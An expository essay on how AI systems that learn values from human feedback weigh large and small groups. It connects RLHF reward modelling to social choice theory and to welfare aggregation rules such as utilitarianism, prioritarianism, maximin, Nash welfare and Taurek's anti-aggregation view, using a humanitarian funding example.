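# How AI systems that learn values should weigh large and small groups

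## What value-learning systems aggregate, and what size and salience mean

A value-learning system is an AI system that infers its goals or standards from human choices, ratings or written instructions, whereas older programs followed rules their designers wrote by hand. Modern chatbots are value-learning systems. The people who supply the choices and ratings disagree, and the people affected by the results have competing interests, so turning the data into behaviour involves combining many claims into one verdict. How to weigh the claims of large and small groups is partly a question for ethics and voting theory, and people debated it long before language models existed.

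In disaster relief, for example, the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) decides which crises receive money and how much. According to CERF (2025), its secretariat consults regression models, built on data since 2014, that estimate a typical grant range from four facts: the kind of emergency, the total funding the response requires, the number of people it targets, and a risk and vulnerability score for the country. A custom AI tool can then draft the recommendation. The Emergency Relief Coordinator, a human official, makes the decision and considers the model's range among other things. Still, a model of this kind reproduces whatever weight past decisions gave to the number of people relative to vulnerability, whether or not anyone ever defended that weight.

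Now suppose the fund's adviser were a more ambitious system that had learned from people's judgements how to rank whole proposals. Two proposals cost the same, and the fund can pay for only one. The first would help two very large populations, each person a little. The second would help two hundred scattered communities whose members are worse off and would each gain more.

Choices like this are common now because money is short. Lilly and Pearson (2026), in *Africa*, report that humanitarian funding has fallen 30% since 2022, to $33 billion last year. According to the UN's overview for 2026, as summarised by Nowak (2026) in *AllotNet*, 239 million people are in need. The UN aims to help 135 million of them and has a core plan for 87 million in case it can't reach that many.

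Researchers have also begun to test language models as allocators. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models a set of 600 written requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and had them rate the requests, rank them, or divide $10,000 among the people asking. The models favoured people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, over those who had caused their own, as human respondents tend to do. Lukk leaves open whether models should share this tendency. Human practice also varies. *Street-Level AI* (2025) contrasts homelessness services, which put the most vulnerable households first, with medical triage, which often prioritises the people who would improve most. A system that learned from caseworkers could therefore rank the same people differently from one that learned from emergency doctors.

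### How a system learns values

The usual value-learning method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version. A model that has already learned to produce text writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one by some criterion such as helpfulness. Many people do this for many prompts.

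Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. A reward model is a second model, typically a neural network, that gives every possible response a score. The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out as follows. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

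P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and the wider the gap between their scores, the more likely the higher-scoring one is to be chosen. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose 100 people compare two responses to a single prompt that asks the adviser which of the two relief proposals to fund. Response A recommends the proposal for the large populations, response B recommends the one for the small communities, and 70 people pick A. If nothing else constrains the scores, the best-fitting gap between them is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 90 people had picked A, the gap would be about 2.2. Fitting the scores therefore converts the number of people who pick each response into a difference in quality. With a 70–30 split, the gap would be 0.85 even if the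 70 hardly cared and the 30 cared a great deal, because each person contributes only a choice.

In the last step, developers train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The strength of this penalty matters a lot. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, the trained model gives each response with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β increases as the penalty weakens. If the original model was equally likely to give A or B, then at β = 1 the trained model recommends A 70% of the time, matching the split among the evaluators. At β = 5 it recommends A almost 99% of the time. The adviser then almost never gives the answer preferred by the 30 people who chose the small communities, although the scores still reflect their disagreement.

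Some developers instead use methods such as Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to make the comparisons. This changes the form of the human input, but as Conitzer and colleagues point out, someone must still decide who has a say over the list.

### Why this is a question of social choice as well as statistics

On the usual statistical reading of the procedure above, each response has one true score, people perceive it imperfectly, and their errors cancel out with enough comparisons. This reading makes sense when ten people measure a table and get slightly different lengths. It also suits many questions people ask a chatbot, since evaluators who disagree about whether a sum is correct cannot all be right.

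It suits the relief proposals much less well, because people may understand both perfectly and still disagree about whether to help more people or worse-off people. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators (the people who supply the comparisons) disagree like this, fitting a reward model becomes a form of preference aggregation, and the fitted score trades off their values in a way nobody chose. If opinion divides 70 to 30, adding a million annotators would give a more precise estimate of that split but would not settle what a system should do about it.

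The field that studies what to do about it is social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine the preferences of many people into one decision. Its best-known result, Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, is that with three or more options no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable requirements unless it makes one person a dictator. Which method to use is therefore a real choice, and it can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

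| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which follows head-to-head majorities and drops the narrowest majority when they form a cycle, elects B. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C. The ballots are complete and sincere, so the example contains no measurement error. Reward learning has a built-in voting rule close to the Borda count, and most people who supply the comparisons have presumably never heard of it.

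### Evaluators and the people affected

The people discussed so far, whose judgements or feedback train the system, are the evaluator groups. The affected groups are the people, or other beings, whose welfare a decision changes. The two can overlap, as when a chatbot's users rate the answers they receive. In the relief case they hardly overlap, because a family in a drought region will probably never compare two drafts of a funding recommendation.

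Conitzer and colleagues similarly distinguish the stakeholders, meaning everyone whom an AI system will affect, from the people who give feedback, whom they treat as a sample of the stakeholders, ideally a representative one. In practice, these samples have mostly come from crowdwork and contracting platforms such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) remarks that if developers fit one reward model to the pooled labels of an unrepresentative set of contractors, the resulting system optimises an implicit aggregation rule and not the preferences of society. Some of those affected could not join any sample. Conitzer and colleagues mention small children and non-human animals, who might need other people to represent them.

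Nowak's AllotNet shows the separation in its cleanest form. It is a small statistical model meant to learn from anonymous survey participants in six languages, who work through twenty-seven dilemmas about scarce aid. The model would then rank other people, namely households that need help, and build a queue for a human to review. The participants are the evaluators and the households are the affected. (So far Nowak has trained it only on the simulated answers of an artificial population, and on no real person's judgements.)

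Whose feedback counts and whose welfare counts are thus separate questions, and a small group can lose out on either. It can be outvoted when its members take part in the training but are too few to move the fitted scores much. It can also be overlooked when its welfare does not figure in the decision, whoever gave the feedback. Even a perfectly representative panel of a country's citizens could agree to ignore a remote valley, while a panel of foreigners who had never been there could consider it carefully. Adding evaluators from the valley to the citizens' panel would improve the valley's chances, though perhaps not by much if they were three people in a thousand.

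People can also be overlooked when everyone agrees they should come first. Nowak cites a cash programme in Togo that ranked households from mobile-phone data to reach the poorest 29%. In the rural evaluation, the ranking missed 53% of those it should have reached. The aim was clear, but the programme estimated need badly, and a different set of evaluators would not have found the missing families.

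### Welfare, preference and judgement

Welfare, preference and judgement are easy to confuse. A person's welfare is how well their life goes for them. A preference is a person's ranking of options by what they would rather have happen. A judgement is a verdict that one option is better by some standard, and a person can reach it without wanting that option. For example, an evaluator might enjoy the funnier of two answers but mark the duller one as more helpful because the instructions asked for helpfulness. Conitzer and colleagues note that people in the field often call such judgements "preferences", and they ask how these judgements relate to what the evaluators actually prefer.

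People's preferences can also differ from their welfare. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes a smart pantry that sees someone eat Doritos whenever they are on the shelf and infers that the person prefers them, though the person may want to eat better and be giving in to habit. The chapter also separates private preferences, which concern only one's own outcomes, from what it calls nosy preferences, which concern what happens to other people. Nearly all the preferences an evaluator expresses about foreign aid are nosy in this sense, and even when they are generous and well informed, they don't measure how the recipients are doing.

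The word "welfare" can mislead in technical papers. Halpern and colleagues use it to mean the average reward that annotators attach to a response. This is reasonable to study if the annotators stand for the people who will use the system, but in the relief case the average could be high while the families waiting for help got nothing. The recorded choice is the same whether an evaluator picks the proposal for the large populations because they think it fairer, because they feel closer to those countries, or because they failed to take in the numbers, as people often do (psychologists call this scope neglect).

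### Size, stake, salience and the number of groups

A group is any set of people that a decision-maker treats as a unit, such as a village, the speakers of a language, or the patients with one disease. Its size is how many people belong to it. The stake is how much one member gains or loses from the decision. Salience is how readily the group comes to mind or holds attention. The number of groups is how many groups an option affects. None of these determines any of the others, but in ordinary life they are often correlated, and people mistake one for another.

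In this example, a delivery brings a month's food for each person in ten villages of 1,000 people, and one newspaper report covers each village. Each row after the first changes one thing.

| What changes | Villages | People in each | Months of food a head | Reports on each village | Person-months of food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Size | 10 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 20,000 |
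| Stake | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Number of groups | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Salience | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 10,000 |

Doubling the size, the stake or the number of villages doubles the food that reaches people. Fifty reports instead of one add no food, though they may well add donations. Relief organisations know this problem. The Loop's *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid* describes donors as deciding in a complex media and political landscape, while the UN's pooled funds are tasked with allocating aid by need. CERF keeps a separate funding window for neglected crises.

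Several of the rules for combining interests also depend on how well off people already are. They treat a month's food for someone close to starvation differently from a month's food for someone merely short of money.

### The two-programme example

We can now put numbers on the relief adviser's choice between Programme L, which helps a few large groups, and Programme S, which helps many small ones.

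| | Programme L | Programme S |
|---|---|---|
| Groups helped | 2 | 200 |
| People in each group | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| People helped in all | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Each person's welfare now | 9 | 4 |
| Gain for each person | 1 | 2 |

The programmes cost the same and the fund can afford only one. Anyone not helped stays at their present level, and nobody outside the 202 groups gains or loses. The figures measure the recipients' own welfare, on a scale where one unit means the same amount for everyone. This is a large assumption, since real funds have no such scale, but it separates disputes about measurement from disputes about how to combine the results. The press has given all 202 groups equal attention, so salience initially favours neither programme.

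L reaches more people, but S reaches people who are worse off, gives each of them more, and reaches a hundred times as many groups. The main rules for combining interests lead to different conclusions about which programme the fund should choose.

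## Adding up welfare and giving priority to the worse off

Utilitarians choose between the programmes by adding. If w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ are the welfare levels of the n people concerned, the best option is the one with the largest

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

Anyone who ends up at the same level under both programmes adds the same amount to both totals, so only the gains affect which total is larger. Programme L gives a million people one unit each, or 1,000,000 in all. Programme S gives 400,000 people two units each, or 800,000. Total welfare is therefore higher under L, wherever the two populations started. Utilitarians usually want to send money to the poor because a dollar tends to raise a poor person's welfare by more. But the figures in the example measure welfare, so the two units per person in the small communities already reflect that larger effect.

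For a long time, nobody gave much of a reason for adding up people's welfare. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affected. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never explained why the overall good should be a sum rather than some other function of people's welfare. The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attempt to explain this.

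### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, approached the question through risk. His argument concerns prospects, meaning options whose outcomes may be uncertain, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The social ranking, which orders prospects from a moral point of view, satisfies the same axioms.
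3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking puts them level. (Economists call this Pareto indifference.)

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Its axioms require a ranking to be complete, so that it compares any two prospects, and transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. By the independence axiom, if A is better than B, then a 30% chance of A is better than a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same outcome in both cases. By the continuity axiom, if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B.

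A ranking that satisfies these axioms can be represented on a numerical scale. We can assign 0 to a person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. If they are indifferent between a certain middling harvest and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling harvest has a utility of 0.7. On this scale, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the founders of the theory.

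Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than a coin toss. Suppose that society consists of Ada and Ben. Write W(a, b) for the social value of an outcome in which Ada has utility a and Ben has utility b, and set W(0, 0) at 0 and W(1, 1) at 1. Now compare two ways of using the coin:

- Shared toss: on heads Ada gets a and Ben gets b, and on tails both get 0.
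- Split toss: on heads Ada gets a and Ben gets 0, and on tails Ada gets 0 and Ben gets b.

Ada has a half chance of a either way, and Ben has a half chance of b either way. Both are indifferent, so the social ranking must put the two tosses level. Since it also obeys expected utility theory,

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b),

and therefore W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

It remains to find W(a, 0). By the definition of utility, Ada is indifferent between a for certain and a probability a of her best outcome. Ben gets 0 in both cases, so he doesn't mind either. The social ranking must again follow, which makes W(a, 0) equal to a times W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Ben. If α stands for W(1, 0) and β for W(0, 1), then

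W(a, b) = αa + βb.

This is a weighted sum of the two utilities, and the argument extends to any number of people. The argument assumes that every combination of individual outcomes is possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi made this assumption explicit only in 1992.

People who care about equality will want to object at the coin toss. If a and b are equal, the shared toss always leaves Ada and Ben equally well off, while the split toss always leaves one worse off than the other. An egalitarian can think the shared toss is better even though neither Ada nor Ben has a personal reason to prefer it. Harsanyi's premises rule this out because they let the social ranking depend only on what each person individually has at stake.

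The economist Peter Diamond objected to independence in 1967. Suppose there is one dose of medicine and it is equally good to give it to Ada or to Ben. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to Ada, though many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender can answer that unfair treatment is itself bad for the person who suffers it, so going without after a fair toss is a different outcome from going without because nobody considered you. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* lists further limits. Continuity rules out goods that are infinitely more valuable than others, and the theorem covers only cases where the probabilities are objective or agreed, which excludes, for example, relief agencies that disagree about the chance of a drought.

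### From a weighted sum to equal weights

The premises leave α and β almost entirely open. In the example with Ada and Ben, they must add up to 1, but they could be 0.9 and 0.1. They could even be 1.5 and −0.5, and then anything that helped Ben would make the outcome worse. Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights requires another postulate.

d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, set out what one has to add. To make every weight positive, it is enough to require that an option which is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall. To make the weights unique, each person must have some pair of prospects between which that person alone is not indifferent. If Ada's and Ben's fortunes always rose and fell together, any division of the weight between them would produce the same ranking.

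Equal weights require anonymity, the condition that an outcome stays equally good when people trade places. Suppose utilities are on a common scale, and Ada at 4 with Ben at 9 is as good as Ada at 9 with Ben at 4. If α and β are the weights on Ada's and Ben's utilities, then 4α + 9β = 9α + 4β, so α = β. Stating anonymity properly requires a broader framework than Harsanyi's, because he worked with one fixed set of utility functions. Mongin (1994) reports that Sen had asked for an independent account of individual utilities, and for weights that stay the same when the utilities change. D'Aspremont and Mongin meet the second demand by letting the numerical scales vary while people's preferences stay fixed.

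*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes a passage from Harsanyi's 1955 paper that derives the average of everyone's utilities from an impartial standpoint, without further ethical postulates. This average gives everyone equal weight. The impartial person imagines having an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's circumstances and tastes. In the relief case, that means five chances in seven of being in one of the large groups and two in seven of being in a small community. The expected gain is then about 0.71 under L and about 0.57 under S. With a fixed population, the average and the sum always rank options the same way.

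The result can depend on the weights. If each member of a small community had slightly more than 1.25 times the weight of each member of a large group, the weighted sum would favour S, and such weights are consistent with Harsanyi's three premises. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for a whole population. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.) The paper again concludes that the AI maximises a weighted sum, for some set of weights. Whoever builds the relief adviser would still have to choose the weights.

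### Whether the theorem is about welfare

Even if Harsanyi's premises are true and everyone has equal weight, it doesn't follow that L is better. The theorem sums von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent how people rank gambles, whereas the numbers in the two-programme example are levels of welfare. If utility rises linearly with welfare, summing one amounts to summing the other, and L is better.

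But utility might be the square root of welfare. Having 4 units of welfare for certain would then be better for a person than a coin toss for 8 or nothing, since √4 is 2 and half of √8 is about 1.4. The sum of everyone's utilities would be about 162,300 for L and 179,800 for S. Both assumptions are compatible with every premise of the theorem.

This is the core of an objection by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote his complaint that Harsanyi has "no independent concept of individual utilities". John Weymark, another economist, added that even summing utilities is partly a matter of convention, because any increasing transformation of a person's utilities orders that person's options in the same way. Replacing each utility U with e^U turns the sum into a product without changing the social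 ranking.

One answer is that the relation between utility and welfare is a straight line. This follows from Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. The hypothesis is initially hard to believe, since it makes a coin toss for double or nothing as good for anyone as keeping what they have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer some indirect support. Given impartiality, the theorem implies that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary choice. This support is rather weak, because someone with barely enough to live on has an obvious reason not to gamble it, and the symmetry of neutrality doesn't remove that reason.

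Fleurbaey and Mongin start instead with an observer who is already a classical utilitarian about outcomes without risk, and suppose that this observer can extend the ranking to gambles while respecting Harsanyi's premises. They prove that the utilities the observer was adding up must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Anyone else who accepts the premises must also rank options by a weighted sum of these utilities. This result answers the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that it gives nobody a reason to become a utilitarian.

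Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about what "well-being" means. She argues that before decision theory, the word had no settled unit even within one person's life, much as "twice the size" might mean twice the height of a box or twice its volume. Other ways of fixing the unit also rely on assumptions. Health economists, for instance, ask how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health, which assumes that welfare adds up over time. She concludes that Harsanyi was entitled to fix the unit using gambles.

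Greaves may well be right about the word, but this doesn't help the fund choose, because someone still has to decide how much a rise from 4 to 6 matters compared with a rise from 9 to 10. An adviser who measured welfare through gambles would have to replace the gains of 1 and 2 with gains on the new scale. If the square root is the right curve, these are about 0.16 for each person in the large groups and 0.45 for each person in the small communities, and a utilitarian would fund S.

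### Comparing welfare between people

Adding also requires a unit that means the same for everyone, and choices between gambles don't provide one. If we double every number on the scales of the people in the small communities, each of them still ranks gambles exactly as before, but the total for S rises to 1,600,000 and exceeds the total for L. Greaves accepts this criticism and says that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism, even if utility and welfare match within each life.

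In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no scientific basis. Harsanyi replied that we make them by the ordinary standards of inductive reasoning. If two people show no observable difference, he argued, we have no grounds to suppose that one gets far more satisfaction from the same income. He admitted that the inference is weaker when they differ observably, even if nothing suggests that the difference affects their satisfaction.

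Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* draws on a proposal by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth to use the smallest perceptible increase in happiness as the unit. The difficulty, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, is that on this measure a person who notices finer differences gains more welfare from the same rise in income. None of these methods is precise, but a fund that refused all such comparisons could not conclude that a starving family gains more from a sack of grain than a comfortable family does.

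### The separateness of persons

Even if welfare could be measured perfectly, the philosopher John Rawls would object to simply adding it up, because he thought that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* explains this with a visit to the dentist. It is prudent to put up with some pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. If the fund chooses L, 400,000 people go without two units each so that a million others can have one unit each, and what the million gain does not compensate the 400,000.

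*Sacrifice and separate persons (2005)* presents a similar complaint by Robert Nozick and a reply by R. M. Hare, a utilitarian. Hare answers that caring about people means seeking their good, and caring about them equally means giving their interests equal weight. A utilitarian does exactly this, and each of the 400,000 counts as much in the total as anyone else.

Hare is right that the sum leaves nobody out, but his reply doesn't show that summing is the only way to give people equal weight. The priority view, maximin and Nash welfare also satisfy anonymity, because none of them depends on who is at which level of welfare. Some critics conclude from the separateness of persons that small benefits to many people should not always be added together and weighed against a large benefit to one. The priority view still adds benefits together, but gives more weight to those that go to people who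 are worse off.

### The priority view

Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in which a parent must choose between moving to the city, where their disabled child could get medical treatment, and moving to the suburbs, where their healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more, but Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the child who is worse off. A utilitarian would consider only the size of the benefits.

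According to the priority view, a benefit of a fixed size matters more the worse off its recipient is. The best option is the one with the largest

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where g is a concave function, one that keeps rising but by less and less. The square root is a convenient example. A rise in welfare from 4 to 6 adds about 0.45, and an equal rise from 9 to 11 adds about 0.32. The large groups gain only one unit each, from 9 to 10, which adds about 0.16. Multiplied by the numbers of people, this gives about 179,800 for S and 162,300 for L, the same totals as before, though they now measure moral importance and have nothing to do with anyone's attitude to risk.

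Giving priority to the worse off differs from valuing equality. If equality were good in itself, a disaster that pushed the large groups down from 9 to 4 would be an improvement in one way, even though nobody gained. This is the levelling-down objection. Parfit noted that the priority view avoids it, because a person's claim depends on how badly off that person is in absolute terms and not on how others are doing. Some egalitarians answer that levelling down would still be worse overall. Parfit (2012) replied that this is not enough, since a moral theory must also be plausible about which facts make outcomes better or worse.

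The most damaging objection to the priority view concerns risk. Suppose that everyone has a welfare of 4, and that a single coin toss would move everyone to 9 or everyone to 0. The expected square root of each person's welfare would fall from 2 to 1.5, so a prioritarian who applies the square-root formula to final outcomes must reject the toss, even though it would raise everyone's expected welfare to 4.5.

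The philosopher Michael Otsuka makes a related point in *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons*. He argues that when a decision affects only one person, nobody else has a competing claim, so the decision should rest on what is prudent for that person. The priority view does not distinguish this case from those with competing claims, so he thinks it also fails to take the separateness of persons seriously.

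Prioritarians can respond in two ways. They can say that the same caution is correct for individuals, in which case the toss isn't better for anyone and the view fits Harsanyi's premises. Or they can accept that a prospect may be better for each person and still worse overall, and drop the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects while keeping it for certain outcomes. Both responses have drawbacks, though these seem less serious than ignoring how badly off people are.

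A more practical difficulty is how to choose the curve. Suppose g raises welfare to a fixed power. A power of 1 gives the plain sum, which favours L, while a power of 0.5, the square root, favours S. The two programmes tie at a power of about 0.66. Two prioritarians who agree on every fact about the programmes could therefore recommend different ones.

### Maximin and leximin

Under maximin, the best option is the one with the highest

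min(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ).

If the fund chooses L, the people in the small communities stay at 4, so the lowest level is 4. If it chooses S, they rise to 6 and the large groups stay at 9, so the lowest level is 6. Maximin therefore favours S, regardless of how many people are in either population.

Rawls made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people choosing principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would turn out to be, would want to make the worst position as good as possible. As Greaves observes, Harsanyi's impartial person answers much the same question with standard decision theory and chooses to maximize average welfare. Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who lived by maximin could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. Rawls thought choosing principles for a society was different, because people behind the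 veil would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would have to live with the result.

Maximin's main weakness is that no gain to anyone else can outweigh even the smallest loss to the worst off. Suppose neither L nor S reaches a shepherd at level 3, and a third programme would spend the whole budget on raising the shepherd to 3.1. Maximin favours the third programme over both L and S, although 1.4 million people then get nothing.

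The same case shows a smaller flaw in the rule, which is now indifferent between L and S because the lowest level is 3 under both. Sen proposed a refinement called leximin that fixes this. It lines people up from worst off to best off under each option and chooses the option with the higher level at the first place where the two lines differ. The shepherd comes first in both lines, with a 3. The next person has 4 under L and 6 under S, so leximin favours S. However, it still puts the shepherd's tenth of a unit above any gain to the others.

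Rawls could fairly say that this is a misuse of his idea. He meant it for a society's basic institutions and for the prospects of its least advantaged class, measured in such things as income and opportunities. He did not offer it as a rule for dividing up a grant. (Machine-learning researchers have since borrowed maximin as a training objective.)

### Nash welfare

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two rational bargainers would settle on the agreement with the largest product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Economists later turned the formula into a standard for whole societies. Nash welfare is the product of everyone's welfare levels,

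w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ.

The bargaining version can't rank the fund's two programmes if the present situation is the fallback, because each programme leaves some people with a gain of zero, which makes both products zero. The social version therefore multiplies welfare levels instead of gains, and these levels have to be positive. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, Nash welfare ranks options as a priority view with g(w) = ln w does. Each person in the small communities goes from 4 to 6, a factor of 1.5, and each person in the large groups goes from 9 to 10, a factor of about 1.11. Summing the logarithms of these factors over everyone who gains gives about 162,200 for S and 105,400 for L.

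One advantage of the product is that it needs no common unit. Doubling the scale of everyone in the small communities reversed the plain sum's ranking, but it doesn't change the product's ranking, because a rise from 8 to 12 is still a factor of 1.5.

The most serious problem with Nash welfare is that it needs a true zero. Adding 20 to every level means the small communities go from 24 to 26 and the large groups from 29 to 30. The gains are the same, but the sum of logarithms now rises by about 33,900 for L and 32,000 for S, which reverses the ranking. The ranking by square roots also reverses, but the plain sum of gains does not change.

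Choosing the zero point means deciding when a life has no welfare at all, which is a substantive question. The choice matters because people near zero have very strong claims: moving one person from 0.001 to 0.002 counts for as much as moving another from 5 to 10. A system that learned only from comparisons could not identify the zero point from its data. In the Bradley–Terry model that Halpern and colleagues describe, only the difference between two scores affects the predicted choice, so adding 20 to every score would fit the data equally well.

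### Exchanging the starting levels

All these rules except the plain sum favoured S. To test whether they protect small groups, we can swap the starting levels, so that people in the two large groups start at 4 and those in the 200 small communities start at 9. Everything else stays the same, including the gains of one and two units.

| Rule | L, original | S, original | L, exchanged | S, exchanged |
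|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Gain in square roots | 162,280 | 179,800 | 236,070 | 126,650 |
| Gain in logarithms (Nash welfare) | 105,360 | 162,190 | 223,140 | 80,270 |
| Lowest level (maximin) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Every rule now favours L. It leads by almost two to one under the square root and by nearly three to one under Nash welfare. The small communities are as small and as numerous as before, and each of their members still stands to gain twice as much, but they are no longer worse off. No figure in the table would change if the 200 communities merged into a single province of 400,000 people. The priority view, Nash welfare and maximin protect people who are badly off, so they help a small group only if its members are badly off.

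## Small benefits to many people against large benefits to a few

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines an accident at a television station. Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His injuries won't get worse if he waits an hour, but the pain will go on. To free him sooner, the station must switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks it should free him at once, however large the audience.

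A utilitarian can't agree for every size of audience. Suppose waiting costs Jones 1,000 units of welfare and the interruption costs each viewer 0.001. A million viewers would together lose as much as Jones, so with any more than that, a utilitarian would let the match go on. The priority view may raise the number of viewers needed, but it also adds up benefits across people, so some number is always enough. Maximin protects Jones however large the audience is, but it gives the shepherd's tenth of a unit the same absolute protection. Many philosophers want a rule that protects Jones without going as far as maximin.

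### Taurek's case against counting

The most radical answer is that numbers never matter in themselves. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines having a life-saving drug that six people need. One of them needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think Taurek should save the five, but he disagrees.

Taurek first argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Asked to give it up because five deaths are worse than one, David could reply, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose a life, and so would David. Taurek then argues that if David may put his own life first, another owner with no special obligation to the five may give him the drug because they like him. But if five deaths were so much worse than one that an impartial owner had to prevent them, liking David would be a poor excuse for letting them happen.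 Taurek concludes that the larger number does not create a duty to save the five.

If he had no favourite among the six people, Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save the five or the one, which gives each person an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people and one. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five instead of one, because five are worth more to him. But a person's death matters to him because of what that person loses, and no one loses five lives. He writes that "suffering is not additive in this way" and that many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

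In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) questions the step from what David may do to what the owner of the drug may do. Taurek accepts that a person may save their own arm instead of a stranger's life, and infers that a bystander may make the same choice for them. Parfit asks whether it could be true that the bystander, but not the arm's owner, ought to save the life. One obvious difference is that the arm's owner would lose an arm and the bystander would lose nothing. People may usually refuse to make huge sacrifices for strangers, but it is hard to see why this permission should extend to someone who isn't being asked to make one.

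### Saving the larger group without adding

Most people who reject full aggregation still want to save five lives instead of one, though Henning (2023) notes that some of them deny any duty to do so. Scanlon and the philosopher Frances Kamm defend saving the larger group with a balancing argument. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ada or Ben, and tosses a coin to decide. Then Cara arrives, and the rescuer could save her along with Ben. If the rescuer still tosses the coin, the decision is the same as it would have been without her, so Cara can complain that her life made no difference. Ada's claim balances Ben's, and Cara's breaks the tie. Because the complaint is Cara's alone, the argument doesn't require adding lives together.

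Taurek could answer that flipping a coin does take Cara into account, because it gives her the same chance as everyone else. The argument needs the further premise that an extra claim on one side must break a tie, and equal concern for each person doesn't obviously imply that premise.

However, Taurek's position has trouble when groups overlap. In a footnote, he credits Robert Schwartz with a case in which the options are to save A, to save A and B, or to save C. Saving A and B is clearly better than saving A alone. But if saving C is just as good as saving A, and just as good as saving both A and B, the three verdicts don't fit into one ranking. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that his view leads to inconsistent choices, and Taurek admitted that it was not completely obvious how to handle such cases. He could say that tossing a coin between options doesn't mean they are equally good, but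 then he needs another explanation of why B's survival matters when the alternative is saving A alone but not when it is saving C.

### Partial aggregation

Partial aggregation lets numbers count when the stakes are close enough. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden instead of saving one person from death. Many would also save one person from death instead of sparing any number of people a very minor harm. He calls the principle that fits both judgements Aggregate Relevant Claims. It works as follows:

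1. Measure the strength of each person's claim. As Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* restates the principle, this depends on how much the person would gain and on how badly off they would otherwise be.
2. Compare each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it, and drop the claim if it is too weak by comparison.
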